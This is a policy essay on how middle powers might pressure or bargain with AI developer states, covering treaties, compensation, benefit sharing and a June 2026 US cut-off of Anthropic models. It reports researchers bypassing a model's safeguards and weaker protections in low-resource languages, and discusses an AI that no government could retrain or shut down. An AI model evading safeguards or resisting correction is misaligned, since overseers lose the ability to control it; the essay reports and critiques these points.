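Even if members acted in unison, the United States could still choose which of them to punish. It could put tariffs on Dutch goods, offer India more chips and leave everyone else alone. Each departure would make leaving more tempting for the remaining members. In an online discussion, Alex Amadori, a co-author of the proposal, called this a good point and conceded that the first version had not dealt with it. He suggested very heavy penalties for defectors, which would discourage members from leaving but also make governments more reluctant to join.

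Compensation might work better. If American tariffs cost the Netherlands 2 percent of its output, or about $26 billion a year, a coalition with $25 trillion of output could cover the whole loss for about 0.1 percent of its income. Members would have to agree to this before the pressure began, when finance ministers would be least likely to be interested.

More fundamentally, Amadori argues that the treaty requires leaders who are convinced of the danger. A leader who thinks that even a successful American superintelligence would end their country's independence will be hard to bribe. Even if that is true of a particular prime minister, the coalition has to survive elections in dozens of countries. Most of the states with chip supplies also rely on American protection, which helped keep several of them out of the Ban Treaty.

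### Is retaliation too unequal?

Money can't replace military protection. The columnist Gideon Rachman writes in The Straits Times that smaller countries are already dangerously dependent and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will make this worse. If the United States withdrew its troops or intelligence, Poland and South Korea could be in danger within weeks, long before a shortage of Dutch chipmaking machines slowed any AI company.

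The proposal's supporters can answer that a large coalition would have some power. The EU and India together have a larger economic output than China, and China got the United States to suspend an export rule in 2025 by restricting rare earths. Europe, Japan, South Korea and others together also have substantial capital, technology and market scale, according to Brookings, although it recommends using them to preserve choice between the superpowers.

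China, however, is a single government with its own nuclear deterrent, and its demand was modest. A coalition of middle powers would ask the United States to give up what its leaders consider the most important technology in the world, while several coalition members would still expect American soldiers to defend them.

### The claimed right to use force

The UN Charter allows self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers also accept force against an attack that is about to happen, but treating the training of a model as an attack would be a new and disputed claim. The Conjecture and ControlAI paper makes a similar claim. *Article XII* of the draft treaty accompanying the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* also invokes the Charter, and holds that the speed and scale of the threat may require pre-emptive action. MIRI's *Summary* of its own agreement accepts narrow cyber and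 military operations against facilities developing superintelligence if other methods fail.

Under MIRI's agreement, the superpowers could use force together against a smaller country, whereas the middle-power treaty would have smaller countries threaten one or both superpowers with force. A superpower that took the threat seriously might put its data centres underground or strike first.

The earlier paper, *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, judged that attempts by middle powers with nuclear weapons to deter dangerous AI development would be "exceedingly shaky", because nobody could define the limit precisely and the response could not be increased in small steps. Yet Amadori later wrote that military deterrence by middle powers had a good chance of working. The graduated penalties partly address the lack of small steps, since members would try several other measures first, but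 they don't make the final limit any clearer. Britain's nuclear missiles also come from a stockpile it shares with the United States.

The reply is that doing nothing also risks war, because a superpower about to lose the race might attack the leader. That risk justifies looking for a way to stop the race, but it does not show that war would be less likely if another group of countries also threatened to attack.

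### Pressure on a superpower that expects to win

The proposal concedes that economic pressure may fail if it comes late. As a rough illustration, suppose complete isolation would cost the United States a tenth of its income for three years, and its leaders valued winning the race at ten years' income. They would accept isolation if continuing raised their chance of winning by more than three percentage points.

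Under the proposal, non-developer states would start early, while the superpowers still doubt that superintelligence is near. Amadori adds that severe economic measures could still slow the race later and give middle powers time to prepare military deterrence. But treaties take time to enter into force. The Montreal Protocol took sixteen months after adoption, with American support, and the Ban Treaty took three and a half years without it.

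*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) replies differently, arguing that the beliefs that might lead the United States to race also make the race self-defeating. If superintelligence would give its owner decisive military power, rivals that want to survive have strong reason to stop the leader by force, and a hurried developer is more likely to lose control of the system. The paper also argues that such a race would undermine liberal democracy. An American president who accepted this argument would have reason to seek an agreement even without an embargo. A president who expected to win quickly and safely would probably reject it, and evidence is the only obvious means middle powers have of changing that president's mind.

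### Leicht's verdict

Leicht calls the proposal "admirably honest" about what it would take for middle powers to stop American and Chinese development, but considers it infeasible. Governments would have to risk everything at once, they could not back out partway, and the first member to defect would gain a lot. Leicht doubts that countries with such different politics would agree to it. Their governments are short of money and anxious about their standing, and would be suspicious of advisers who asked them to sacrifice national interests for a global mission.

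Leicht also thinks that merely making the proposal prominent would do harm. Americans could fairly see it as an attempt to regulate their economy without asking their voters, and would then trust AI safety campaigners less. This objection seems weaker, because Americans would bear only part of the damage from a catastrophe, and the people who would bear the rest can't vote in the United States. But it is still a political problem for anyone who also needs Congress to act.

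The record so far supports Leicht on feasibility. The proposal's shared retaliation and delayed start make joining easier, but they don't create the conviction that Amadori says the treaty needs, and no government has shown that conviction yet.

Leicht does think a few countries might one day try something similar out of desperation. Those that supply the chip industry have leverage, and if AI badly damaged their economies or their security, they might use it even if doing so would be ruinous for them. By then, though, the systems doing the damage would be very capable, and a superpower that owned them would be much more likely to think it was about to win.

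## Paying countries for the risk they bear

Payments might avoid the retaliation that threats of embargoes and market bans invite, because both sides can benefit. Developers or their governments could compensate other countries for accepting the risk, or other countries could pay developers to be careful. Developers could also share AI's benefits with countries that support common safety rules, which is usually called benefit sharing.

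Only payment for caution is aimed directly at getting a developer to take less risk. Compensation could also reduce risk-taking if it were high enough. Benefit sharing does so only if the common rules bind the developer as well as the countries receiving payment.

### What the two sides could offer each other

In the invented example from the opening section, speed leaves the developer state 2 better off than caution would, and outsiders 11 worse off. The developer state can't compensate them in full and still prefer speed. Speed is worth 10 to it, so after paying 11 it would have −1, while caution is worth 8. But the outsiders could offer anything between 2 and 11 for caution. If they paid 6, the developer state would end up with 14 instead of 10, and the outsiders with −10 instead of −15.

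The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that if bargaining cost nothing, two sides would reach the efficient result regardless of which one the law favored. In the example, the company is cautious either way, but the law decides who pays. No law entitles Peru to payment from a company that merely exposes it to danger. Peru would therefore have to pay the company to avoid a risk Peru did not create, which many governments would call protection money.

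The bargain also requires some agreement about the odds, but it depends mostly on how much danger the outsiders see in speed. A developer state that saw no extra danger in speed would still accept any payment above 6, which the outsiders could afford. But if both sides put the chance of catastrophe from speed at 1.5 percent instead of 3, caution would be worth only 2 to the outsiders and would cost the developer state 5, so no price would suit both.

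Both sides would also have to keep their promises. The buyers would need to know that the developer had slowed down, which they can't see from outside. A developer might announce a reckless training run in the hope that someone would pay it to cancel. And if the outsiders were ten equal states, none would gain enough from caution to pay the minimum of 2 alone.

Rivalry between developers raises the price of getting one to slow down. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models three laboratories that each count only part of the danger they create together, but keep the whole gain from moving faster. In the model's main version, removing the prize for coming first closes more than 90 percent of the gap between racing and coordinated development. If the laboratories already take the shared danger fully into account, removing the prize still closes 39 percent. These shares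 depend on the model's assumptions and are smaller in a version where laboratories are less inclined to race. Still, buyers would probably get more for their money by paying all the leading developers to slow down together than by paying one to fall behind.

### Has anyone paid for restraint?

In 2007, Ecuador offered to leave the oil under part of the Yasuní national park in the ground if other countries paid it $3.6 billion, about half of what the oil was expected to earn. By August 2013 it had received about $13 million, and President Rafael Correa gave up the plan. Every country would have benefited from the lower emissions, but nearly all waited for someone else to pay.

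Norway had more success with Brazil. From 2008 it promised up to $1 billion for Brazil's Amazon Fund, with payments that depended on reductions in deforestation. Norway suspended the payments in 2019, when deforestation was rising and the Brazilian government had dissolved the committees that ran the fund. Norway was willing to pay without waiting for other rich countries, and satellites could measure deforestation, but they can't measure an AI company's restraint.

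AI restraint would cost far more. If a year's delay reduced OpenAI's value by a fifth, its shareholders would lose $250 billion at the $1.25 trillion valuation of its latest funding round. Buying the same delay from four companies of that size would cost $1 trillion, or about 1.5 percent of the annual output of all countries except the United States and China. Governments could raise that much if they were frightened enough. But the US government also wants its companies to stay ahead of China for military reasons, and it would be hard to put a dollar value on that.

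Smaller payments for caution are more realistic. Britain's AI Security Institute tests developers' models at British taxpayers' expense, which is in effect a payment in kind. A group of countries could extend this by paying for outside tests, or by compensating a developer for a few weeks' delay while evaluators finish.

### Can money compensate for extinction?

Compensation is ordinary for damage short of extinction. In 1978 a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor broke up over northern Canada. A 1972 convention makes a state that launches a space object liable for the damage the object does on the ground, whether or not the state was careless. Canada claimed about 6 million Canadian dollars for the clean-up, and the Soviet Union paid 3 million. A similar rule for AI would give developers a reason for caution, but only up to what they could pay. A company that caused a pandemic would go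 bankrupt long before it had compensated the victims.

Countries would have to be paid for extinction risk in advance, as workers are paid extra for dangerous jobs, because nobody would be left to compensate afterward. American regulators use this extra pay to value safety measures, and put the benefit at roughly $13 million for each death a measure is expected to prevent. In a world of 8.2 billion people, an added extinction risk of one percentage point means 82 million expected deaths. At the American value, fair compensation would be more than $1,000 trillion, about nine times the world's annual output. Even at $1 million per life, which allows for lower incomes elsewhere, it would be $82 trillion.

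These sums stretch the method well beyond its purpose. A miner who accepts danger money faces a small risk and expects his family and country to survive him. If everyone died, nobody would be left to inherit, and future generations would never exist. Children also can't agree to the price. The calculation still suggests that no developer could afford to buy the world's consent to a risk of this size, so a real duty to compensate would amount to a ban.

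Someone who favors faster AI development could reply that developers would compensate countries with benefits such as new medicines. About 62 million people die each year. If getting advanced AI a year earlier prevented a fifth of one year's deaths, it would save about 12 million lives. If we count only people alive today, that would justify an added extinction risk of about 0.15 percentage points, but not one percentage point. The argument is reasonable, but it assumes that the cures would reach people in poor countries, and markets alone often fail to deliver them.

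### Proposals for sharing AI's benefits

Most writing on benefit sharing starts from fairness. In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue that everyone has a moral claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, including people who did nothing to create it. They distinguish this from a claim to a say in governing the technology or controlling its risks. A country could therefore receive everything their principle entitles it to and still have no influence over the danger. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) mentions an argument closer to compensation, that everyone should share the benefits because everyone shares some of the risk.

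*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest survey of what developers could share. Its examples include the Windfall Clause, a 2019 proposal for companies to promise to give away part of any profits above a very high threshold. The last column of this table adds rough judgements.

| What is shared | Example | Who would pay | Main weakness |
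|---|---|---|---|
| Profits | Windfall Clause | AI companies | Pays nothing until profits are enormous |
| Shares | A public fund that owns AI stocks and distributes the dividends | Governments | Gives recipients a stake in fast growth |
| Computing power | Subsidised chips or cloud services | Developer states and companies | Recipients could train dangerous models |
| Model access | Lower prices in poor countries, or subsidies | Companies or donor governments | The provider can cut it off |

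If the Windfall Clause applied to profits above 1 percent of world output, a company would owe nothing on its first $1.2 trillion a year, several times what any company has ever earned. A levy could start much lower. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) lists taxes withheld where income arises, royalties and internationally governed funds as possibilities. It also rejects the idea that the country hosting a leading AI company has the only legitimate claim on its profits. But Canada repealed a 3 percent tax on large technology companies' digital revenue in 2025, after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. A levy imposed without American consent would probably provoke the same response.

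Cheaper access would matter a lot in the poorest countries. In January 2025, a year's subscription to ChatGPT Plus cost at least a fifth of average annual income there, according to Dennis and colleagues. They doubt that companies will cut prices much, since some already lose money and users elsewhere could disguise their location to get the discount.

Several proposals would trade these benefits for safety. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggests an international body that would offer its members safe AI if they joined agreements on stricter regulation or limits on military AI. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes an American-led partnership in which allies would help train a frontier model and then use it directly or through licensed companies at home. *Sharing the AI Windfall* discusses "Chips for Peace", a plan for a coalition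 whose members would regulate AI at home, keep dangerous capabilities from spreading, and receive benefits that make up for the burden of regulation.

In these plans, the developer state usually pays other countries, mostly for restraint. Recipients promise to regulate, guard against theft or give up rival projects. That could make the world safer, especially if it gave the leading developers a large enough lead to slow down, a hope expressed in *Sharing the AI Windfall*. But nothing obliges a leader to slow down. Countries that want the leader to be careful would have to write its duties into the same agreement, for example by promising to enforce American export controls only while American developers submit to outside testing.

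### What existed in 2026

The most developed official plan is a Global Fund for AI, which the UN secretary-general (2025) set out in a report on financing. The fund would start with $1 billion to $3 billion and spend two to four years giving the least prepared countries a minimum level of computing power, data, skills and models. In 2024, 84 percent of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy.

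Governments and charities would provide most of the money, and all contributions would be voluntary. The report also suggests that large technology platforms donate 0.01 to 0.05 percent of the value of relevant transactions. At the higher rate, raising $3 billion would take $6 trillion of transactions. The report bases this idea on an airline ticket charge that has raised over $2.5 billion for global health since 2006, but France and other countries required airlines by law to collect that charge.

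António Guterres asked for a $3 billion fund at the New Delhi summit in February 2026 (UN News, *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund*, 2026). In July he was still promising to present recommendations for it soon (Eastleigh Voice, *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund*). The full amount would come to 37 cents for each person in the world, and to less than half a percent of what Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta expected to spend on capital projects that year.

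Some money is already available, but none of it is known to depend on how carefully a developer works. The Digital Cooperation Fund (2026), a pooled UN fund, has a section for AI governance that supports the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue. In September the Gates Foundation pledged $1 billion to improve access to AI, according to AsiaOne's *Gates Foundation warns AI could widen inequality* (2026). OpenAI's 2025 restructuring gave its nonprofit foundation about 26 percent of the company and ended the cap on investors' profits. OpenAI's foundation chooses its own causes, and foreign governments have no claim on its shares.

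At the General Assembly that month, the Congolese prime minister backed a fund for AI skills and infrastructure and linked AI to her country's cobalt, according to *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026). She did not threaten to withhold the cobalt. A government that wants to be paid usually needs something the payer would miss. Indonesia once had such leverage because it held samples of a virus that others needed.

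### Indonesia's bird-flu samples

For about fifty years, countries had sent influenza samples to laboratories that worked with the World Health Organization (WHO). The laboratories tracked how the viruses were changing and gave strains to vaccine makers for free. In late 2006 Indonesia, which had more human deaths from H5N1 bird flu than any other country, stopped sending its samples. *Influenza Virus Samples, International Law, and Global Health Diplomacy* explains that an Australian company had developed a vaccine from an Indonesian strain. Indonesia couldn't afford the vaccine. The WHO also acknowledged that others had sought patents on modified samples without the consent of the countries that supplied them.

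Indonesia withheld samples for most of 2007 and demanded better access to vaccines. It resumed some sharing in September, but *Sharing H5N1 Viruses to Stop a Global Influenza Pandemic*, written during the dispute, found the basic disagreement unresolved. Other developing countries supported Indonesia and wanted the standard contract for samples to guarantee benefits and settle who could patent the results. Richer countries wanted to leave both subjects out of the contract. The two sides had still not agreed in 2009, according to *Attitudes towards transfers of human tissue samples across borders*.

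In 2011 WHO members adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework. *Navigating the policy landscape* describes its two contracts, one for transfers between laboratories in the WHO's network and a legally binding one between the WHO and any outside company that receives samples. Vaccine makers can meet their obligations by, for example, reserving a tenth of the vaccine they make in a pandemic for the WHO, either donated or sold at an affordable price. Companies that use the network also together pay about $28 million a year, half of its estimated running costs. Developing countries got much of what they wanted on benefits but less on patents, because companies may still patent their products.

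Most of the annual payments have arrived, and they have funded laboratories and training. The WHO has also signed contracts that it expects to provide more than 400 million doses, but there has been no influenza pandemic since 2011 to test whether they would arrive on time. Experience from other pandemics is discouraging. In *One world, one health*, the virologist Malik Peiris recalls that the WHO sent vaccines to developing countries in 2009, though not enough for everyone. That year, Australia made its own manufacturer supply Australians before exporting to the United States. In the Covid pandemic, which the influenza framework did not cover, an international programme delivered less than half of the two billion doses it had planned for 2021.

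Indonesia still achieved more than most countries that have tried to use leverage in AI. It controlled something foreign laboratories needed, refusing cost it little money, and no country was going to impose sanctions over virus samples. Its demand was also modest, since it wanted a share of the vaccines and did not ask companies to stop making them. But its threat also endangered Indonesians, who would have been the first to die from a mutation that went unnoticed in Jakarta.

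A country loses such leverage once what it withholds is available elsewhere. In 2016 Brazilian law made it hard for foreign researchers to get samples of the Zika virus. *Application of the Nagoya Protocol to veterinary pathogens* reports that negotiations became pointless when the virus reached Puerto Rico, where American government scientists could collect their own samples.

The closest equivalent in AI may be evidence about failures. Australia has records of what an OpenAI agent did inside its health statistics database. According to a November 2026 brief by the UN's scientific panel, summarised in UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, users can bypass safety protections more easily in some languages with little training data. Speakers of those languages could test for such weaknesses, and their governments could ask for safer models or a share of the proceeds in return. But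 developers could hire testers themselves, so this leverage is probably closer to Brazil's than to Indonesia's.

### Nuclear technology in return for inspections

The International Atomic Energy Agency was a much larger attempt to trade technology for restraint. It opened in 1957, four years after President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech, and it inspects civilian nuclear sites and helps countries use nuclear technology. Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty later confirmed the exchange. The agency's technical cooperation fund aims to raise about €90 million a year and supports projects in around 150 countries, many of them in medicine, farming and water management. American officials still present this help as a reward for renouncing nuclear weapons. *Nuclear Technical Cooperation* (Ford, 2018), delivered at an agency conference, is one example.

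The help has brought benefits, but some of it also spread the means to make bombs. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful research and that used heavy water from the United States. American suppliers also sent research reactors abroad with highly enriched uranium, which can be used in weapons. The United States later spent decades converting the reactors to low-enriched fuel and taking the uranium back.

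*Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (Brown and Kaplow, 2014) examined the agency's projects since 1972 and found that countries that received help with the nuclear fuel cycle were more likely to seek weapons. Countries that already wanted a bomb may have asked for this help, so the link doesn't prove that the help caused the weapons programmes. Hymans (2011) argues that civilian cooperation may often have weakened weapons programmes in developing countries, partly by making it easier for their scientists to take jobs abroad. The evidence is mixed, but it gives a reason to treat help with a cancer clinic differently from help with a reprocessing plant.

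That distinction is hard to apply to general-purpose AI. *Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests sharing specialised tools, or models one to three generations behind the best, through monitored access that the provider can withdraw. This is safer than handing over model weights or unmonitored chips. But such access may be worth little, because anyone can already download models not far behind the frontier. The most valuable access is to models that developers hold back, often because they are dangerous.

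Dennis and colleagues think a country that expects a share of the gains from AI has less reason to build its own frontier model. But they also cite work suggesting that shared technology could bring a country close enough to the leaders that it joins the race.

### Whose consent does the money buy?

A government can accept payment for a danger that falls on people who never receive the money. The United States tested 67 nuclear weapons in the Marshall Islands between 1946 and 1958. In an agreement that took effect in 1986, the islands' government accepted $150 million as a full settlement of all claims, and the people affected lost much of their legal recourse. A tribunal set up under the agreement later awarded more than $2 billion for illness and damaged land, but the money ran out and most of the awards remain unpaid.

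Direct cash payments would stop officials from keeping the money, but the recipients would still have no way to refuse the deal. Payment could also weaken the demand for safety. A government that relies partly on dividends from AI shares will worry about anything that lowers them, including a delay for testing. It would be in much the same position as Abu Dhabi's MGX, which holds shares in Anthropic.

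### Would developers keep their promises?

Under benefit sharing, countries usually cooperate now in return for gains that arrive later. Rich countries have a poor record with such promises. Dennis and colleagues note that in 2023 only five of 31 wealthy donor countries met the UN's foreign aid target of 0.7 percent of national income. The fund that paid poorer countries to give up ozone-destroying chemicals did better, but its donors needed those countries to keep complying.

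A developer state might stop needing other countries. *Sharing the AI Windfall* points out that very advanced AI could let the leading country break almost any agreement with little harm to itself. If other governments expect this, they may refuse a deal that would otherwise suit everyone. Dependence on foreign AI makes their position worse, because a country that runs its hospitals and tax office on a foreign model would have trouble objecting if the provider changed the terms.

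Paying early would help. Developer states could put money in escrow, hand over shares at the start, or exchange small, reversible steps with outsiders, so that neither side loses much if the other breaks a promise. Outsiders should probably value a laboratory or a power station today more than a percentage of profits in 2035. Early payment can't protect them, though, from a country that no longer fears any penalty. *Sharing the AI Windfall* therefore distinguishes benefit sharing from power sharing, which could include a say in when and how to deploy the most advanced systems. A right to block a dangerous training run would be worth more to outsiders than any of the funds proposed so far, but the American government, which rejects even a UN panel's advice, is very unlikely to grant it.

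## The June 2026 cut-off and what governments want: safety or access

Governments outside the AI race can't block a training run, and in June 2026 they found they couldn't count on using the finished models either. For eighteen days the United States barred all foreigners from Anthropic's two newest models. Other governments had to decide quickly what to ask Washington for, and most of those that spoke up asked for access.

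### How the United States cut off access

In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software, so they could fix their own code before attackers found them. It did not release the model to the public because attackers could have used it too. On 2 June it extended this programme, Project Glasswing, to about 150 more organisations in more than fifteen countries, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The new organisations included suppliers of power, water and health care. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic brings its most powerful Mythos AI model to India* lists Canada, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea among the other countries.

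A week later Anthropic released a stronger model in two versions. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and was open to everyone. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few Glasswing partners. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both.

Accounts differ on whether the United States withdrew the models altogether or only from foreigners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered "any foreign national", inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic switched the models off for Americans too because the order took effect immediately and the company could not reliably check users' nationality, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It said its other models were unaffected, apparently including the Mythos Preview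 it had just promised to the new partners.

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify software flaws. Anthropic replied that weaker models could find the same flaws. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, but outsiders could not compare the two accounts because the government did not publish the order or its reasons. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* considers a 2018 export-control law the likely legal basis. The Commerce Department regularly uses that law to send American companies private letters about particular Chinese buyers, but it had never used the law this broadly.

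On 26 June the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. The same day OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, about 20 according to The Stack's *OpenAI releases our strongest model yet*. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes this limit as a government request, which the company accepted while objecting to the practice as a long-term default. Some accounts instead describe the limit as a ban on public release.

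The Commerce Department withdrew its controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, with a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases. Foreign Glasswing partners waited longer for Mythos 5. Anthropic also promised the American government expanded early access to its most capable models, prompt notice of serious safeguard failures, and computing power for government tests. Some of this continued existing work. The company's announcement contains no similar promise to any other government.

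Washington kept control when it lifted the restrictions. The Commerce Department can withdraw access again, as Axios points out in *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). By mid-July the administration was deciding which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (2026).

### What other governments asked for

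Britain asked for an exemption and the United States refused, according to DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026). City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* cites American officials who expected any relaxation to apply worldwide and a source who saw "zero chance" of special treatment for Britain.

The leaders of the G7 group of rich democracies met in France a few days after the order. The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026) reports that Ursula von der Leyen told them sharing the best models was in the "mutual interest" of Europe and the United States, and that the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, wanted the technology to be available to all countries. India's prime minister, a guest, also called for broad access. techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026) describes talks about a "trusted partners" scheme,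 under which chosen countries or companies could use American models for cyber defence. But the G7 leaders' joint statement on the economy did not promise anyone access. It only asked finance ministers to discuss AI's risks and opportunities and cyber experts to share information.

President Macron came closest to a threat when he warned that his side would not buy models that someone could switch off overnight. But he wanted a reliable supply and did not make the purchase depend on safety.

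Some officials did mention safety. According to *AI takes centre stage at G7* (Bertuzzi, 2026), the European Commission accepted that serious AI risks justified protective measures but objected to measures that discriminated against trusted partners. Omran Sharaf, an Emirati assistant foreign minister, told Axios that including partners would let countries apply "similar standards" instead of having rules imposed on them.

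The governments that asked for access may still have cared about safety. The order sorted users by nationality, so it treated a German hospital's security team as a greater danger than an anonymous American. A government could reasonably object to that and still want dangerous models held back. But after the United States restricted a frontier model over a safety concern, no other government is publicly known to have asked for a longer pause or a share in the testing.

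No government is publicly known to have threatened to withhold supplies, although Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands had lost access. The EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, the American supply-chain initiative, while the restrictions were in force. Foreign pressure probably did little to end the restrictions. Anthropic's new filter dealt with the American government's complaint, and more than 170 technology executives had warned that the ban would damage American leadership in AI.

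This is weak evidence of what governments want in general. It consists mostly of public remarks made over about three weeks, when governments that had just lost access would naturally ask for it back. Officials may have raised testing in private. In September, after the summer's accidents, leaders and ministers of 20 countries did call for mandatory tests.

### Carnegie's four scenarios

In the Carnegie Endowment's October 2026 paper, Winter-Levy and colleagues use the June episode to argue that countries should prepare for several possible futures. Their four scenarios differ in how fast the best models improve and in the size of the "frontier premium", the gap in ability between the leading models and those that anyone can download or buy cheaply.

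They call the combination of fast progress and a large gap Chokepoint World. In it, more computing power keeps producing much better models, and developers learn to prevent distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. The United States keeps its lead in chips and moves further ahead of China. It then has the means and the motive to restrict the best systems, and allies may get them only for selected government agencies, if at all.

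The positions of the other three scenarios in this table are inferred from their names. The last column gives rough judgements of what each scenario would mean for outsiders who want more caution.

| Scenario | Progress | Gap | Prospects for restraining developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint World | Fast | Large | Few developers to restrain, but their governments would resist hardest |
| Tiered Access | Slow | Large | Few developers, and time to negotiate over testing |
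| Transform or Die | Fast | Small | Many companies could soon build dangerous models, so restraining a few would achieve little |
| Adopt for Advantage | Slow | Small | Many companies to restrain, but more time to prepare |

Winter-Levy and colleagues think a position in the supply chain is valuable in almost every future, and most valuable in those where AI most threatens a country's economic and political standing. They recommend it mainly as insurance, because Washington might be reluctant to cut off a country that supplies something American developers need.

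The June order gave no exemption to countries with chokepoints, which suggests that having one is weak insurance against losing access. But officials in Washington may not have considered supplies, and no supplier reminded them. A government that wants this protection would probably have to say in advance what it would do if it lost access.

A cut-off from a model takes effect the same day, while withholding supplies takes longer to affect developers. Under the assumptions used earlier for a Taiwanese chip embargo, American developers would have had only about 4 percent less computing power than planned after eighteen days, and a halt in Dutch machine deliveries would hardly have affected them in that time. The ability to withhold supplies therefore protects a country better against a long exclusion than against a sudden one.

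### Forethought's bargain

Forethought wants US allies to bargain with the United States, which needs their help to stay ahead of China. In return for chips and diplomatic support, they would demand the same commercial terms as American companies and comparable access for their armed forces. They could strengthen their position by hosting data centres, by using AI so widely that developers would lose a lot of revenue by cutting them off, and by investing in developers once those companies go public.

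The bargain needs a credible alternative, and Forethought sees only one, China. If the United States denied allies its models, they would have to be willing to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead. Forethought admits that this is far outside what politicians would consider today. Carrying out the threat would also be dangerous for safety, because it would give the second-placed developer state the hardware it lacks and leave the leader even less time for caution.

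Later, the United States might become strong enough to break the deal. To guard against this, allies could demand "kill switches" on American data centres, some way to destroy them if Washington withdrew access. If the United States still seemed headed for global dominance, allies should first ask for a pause. Forethought thinks Washington might refuse, since it would give up a lot by pausing if it thought the risk of losing control of AI was low.

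The last demand would be that any superintelligence refuse to help crush other countries. On the optimistic view, the United States would give up little, because it could still grow as rich as it liked. But the promise would bind only if no future American government could retrain, switch off or replace the system. Forethought concedes that this would in effect permanently hand military and political power to AI. Allies would also have trouble verifying the promise, since they would need to know who would win a struggle between the system and people trying to overrule it.

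One of AI safety researchers' greatest fears is a system that nobody can correct, because its makers could not repair it if they had got some other aim wrong. This protection against American power could therefore make AI itself more dangerous. Forethought's smaller first steps do not carry this risk. Allies could ask to see how developers instruct the models that the American government uses, and argue that military AI should obey international law.

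### Leicht's case for national interest

Leicht thinks neither European rules nor a middle-power treaty can steer American developers, and wants governments to focus on what happens at home. In Leicht's view, middle powers may suffer misuse of AI first and worst, because their governments are paying less attention than Washington and their citizens are rich enough to attract criminals. Since these governments can't regulate the models effectively, Leicht thinks they should pay for defences, and sees European rearmament as a chance to do so.

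Leicht also worries that if AI replaces workers in Europe, their income could move to American companies, where European governments would have little chance of taxing it. The US government can tax the companies that profit and support Americans who lose their jobs. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) therefore want middle powers to compete at adapting their economies and public services to AI, and think these countries could even lead in doing so.

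Resilience can help outsiders a great deal even if it changes nobody else's behaviour. In the invented example from the opening section, outsiders lose 600 in a catastrophe, and the developer state's choice of speed over caution leaves them 11 worse off. If defences halved the damage to 300, outsiders would gain 9 without changing that choice or needing Washington's consent, nearly as much as the 11 they would gain from successful pressure. But halving the damage is a generous assumption. Better hospitals and networks would help against a pandemic or a cyberattack, but much less against AI that had permanently escaped human control.

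Leicht's *A roadmap for AI middle powers* argues that countries need strategic leverage to keep access to the strongest models if governments start guarding them. Leicht also thinks that middle powers might one day affect how others develop AI, but only after they have become strong by pursuing their own interests.

### What the Astralis call adds

The Astralis Foundation is less willing to wait. It expected to spend about $10 million through a call for proposals on how middle powers can stay relevant and help make AI safer, with most grants between $100,000 and $2 million. Leicht is one of the call's advisers, so people who disagree about what leverage can achieve still want to fund some of the same work.

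The foundation gives three examples of middle powers that have already made AI safer. The EU passed binding rules for frontier developers, Britain created the first AI safety institute, and Singapore brought together researchers from China, the United States and elsewhere to agree on research priorities. Only the EU's rules carry a penalty. Britain and Singapore offered expertise and a place to meet, which developers and governments were free to refuse. The examples are better evidence that outsiders can be useful than that they can force anyone to be careful.

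The foundation also thinks that reliable access to frontier AI will become necessary for a functioning economy and for national security. It wants middle powers to have that access and influence over safety, but they may not be able to get both with the same threat.

### When access and safety conflict

Suppose the Dutch government told Washington that it would let ASML keep supplying its machines only if Dutch users kept their access to American models. It could also demand outside testing, but Washington might offer the access and refuse the testing. The Dutch government would then have to turn down access that its voters and companies wanted in order to hold out for testing, whose benefits it would share with the whole world. The June requests suggest that most governments would take the access.

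Dependence makes such a refusal harder each year. Chatham House warns that countries which align with one AI superpower have few options if its priorities shift. Wider use of American models also brings their developers more revenue, some of which funds faster development.

On the other hand, the EU needs access to have any leverage through its market. The Commission can't threaten to remove a model that Washington has already withheld from Europe. So far, wanting access has not stopped the Commission from speaking out. On 1 July its spokesman said it wanted to intensify talks with Anthropic about Mythos, but that EU legislation was not up for negotiation. By October it had sent Anthropic and OpenAI formal demands for information. However, the Commission risks little by asking for information, and it has not yet had to choose between restricting a model and keeping it.

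### Would a shared frontier project help?

Some governments and analysts want middle powers to escape this dependence by building a frontier model together. *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* describes how this might work. The countries would set up something much like a private AI company, give it enormous computing power, hire leading engineers and let them work without interference. Each government would appoint one official to translate between its politicians and the engineers. Finance ministries would have to fund the project as they would a warplane, because the country needs it and not because they expect to earn the money back.

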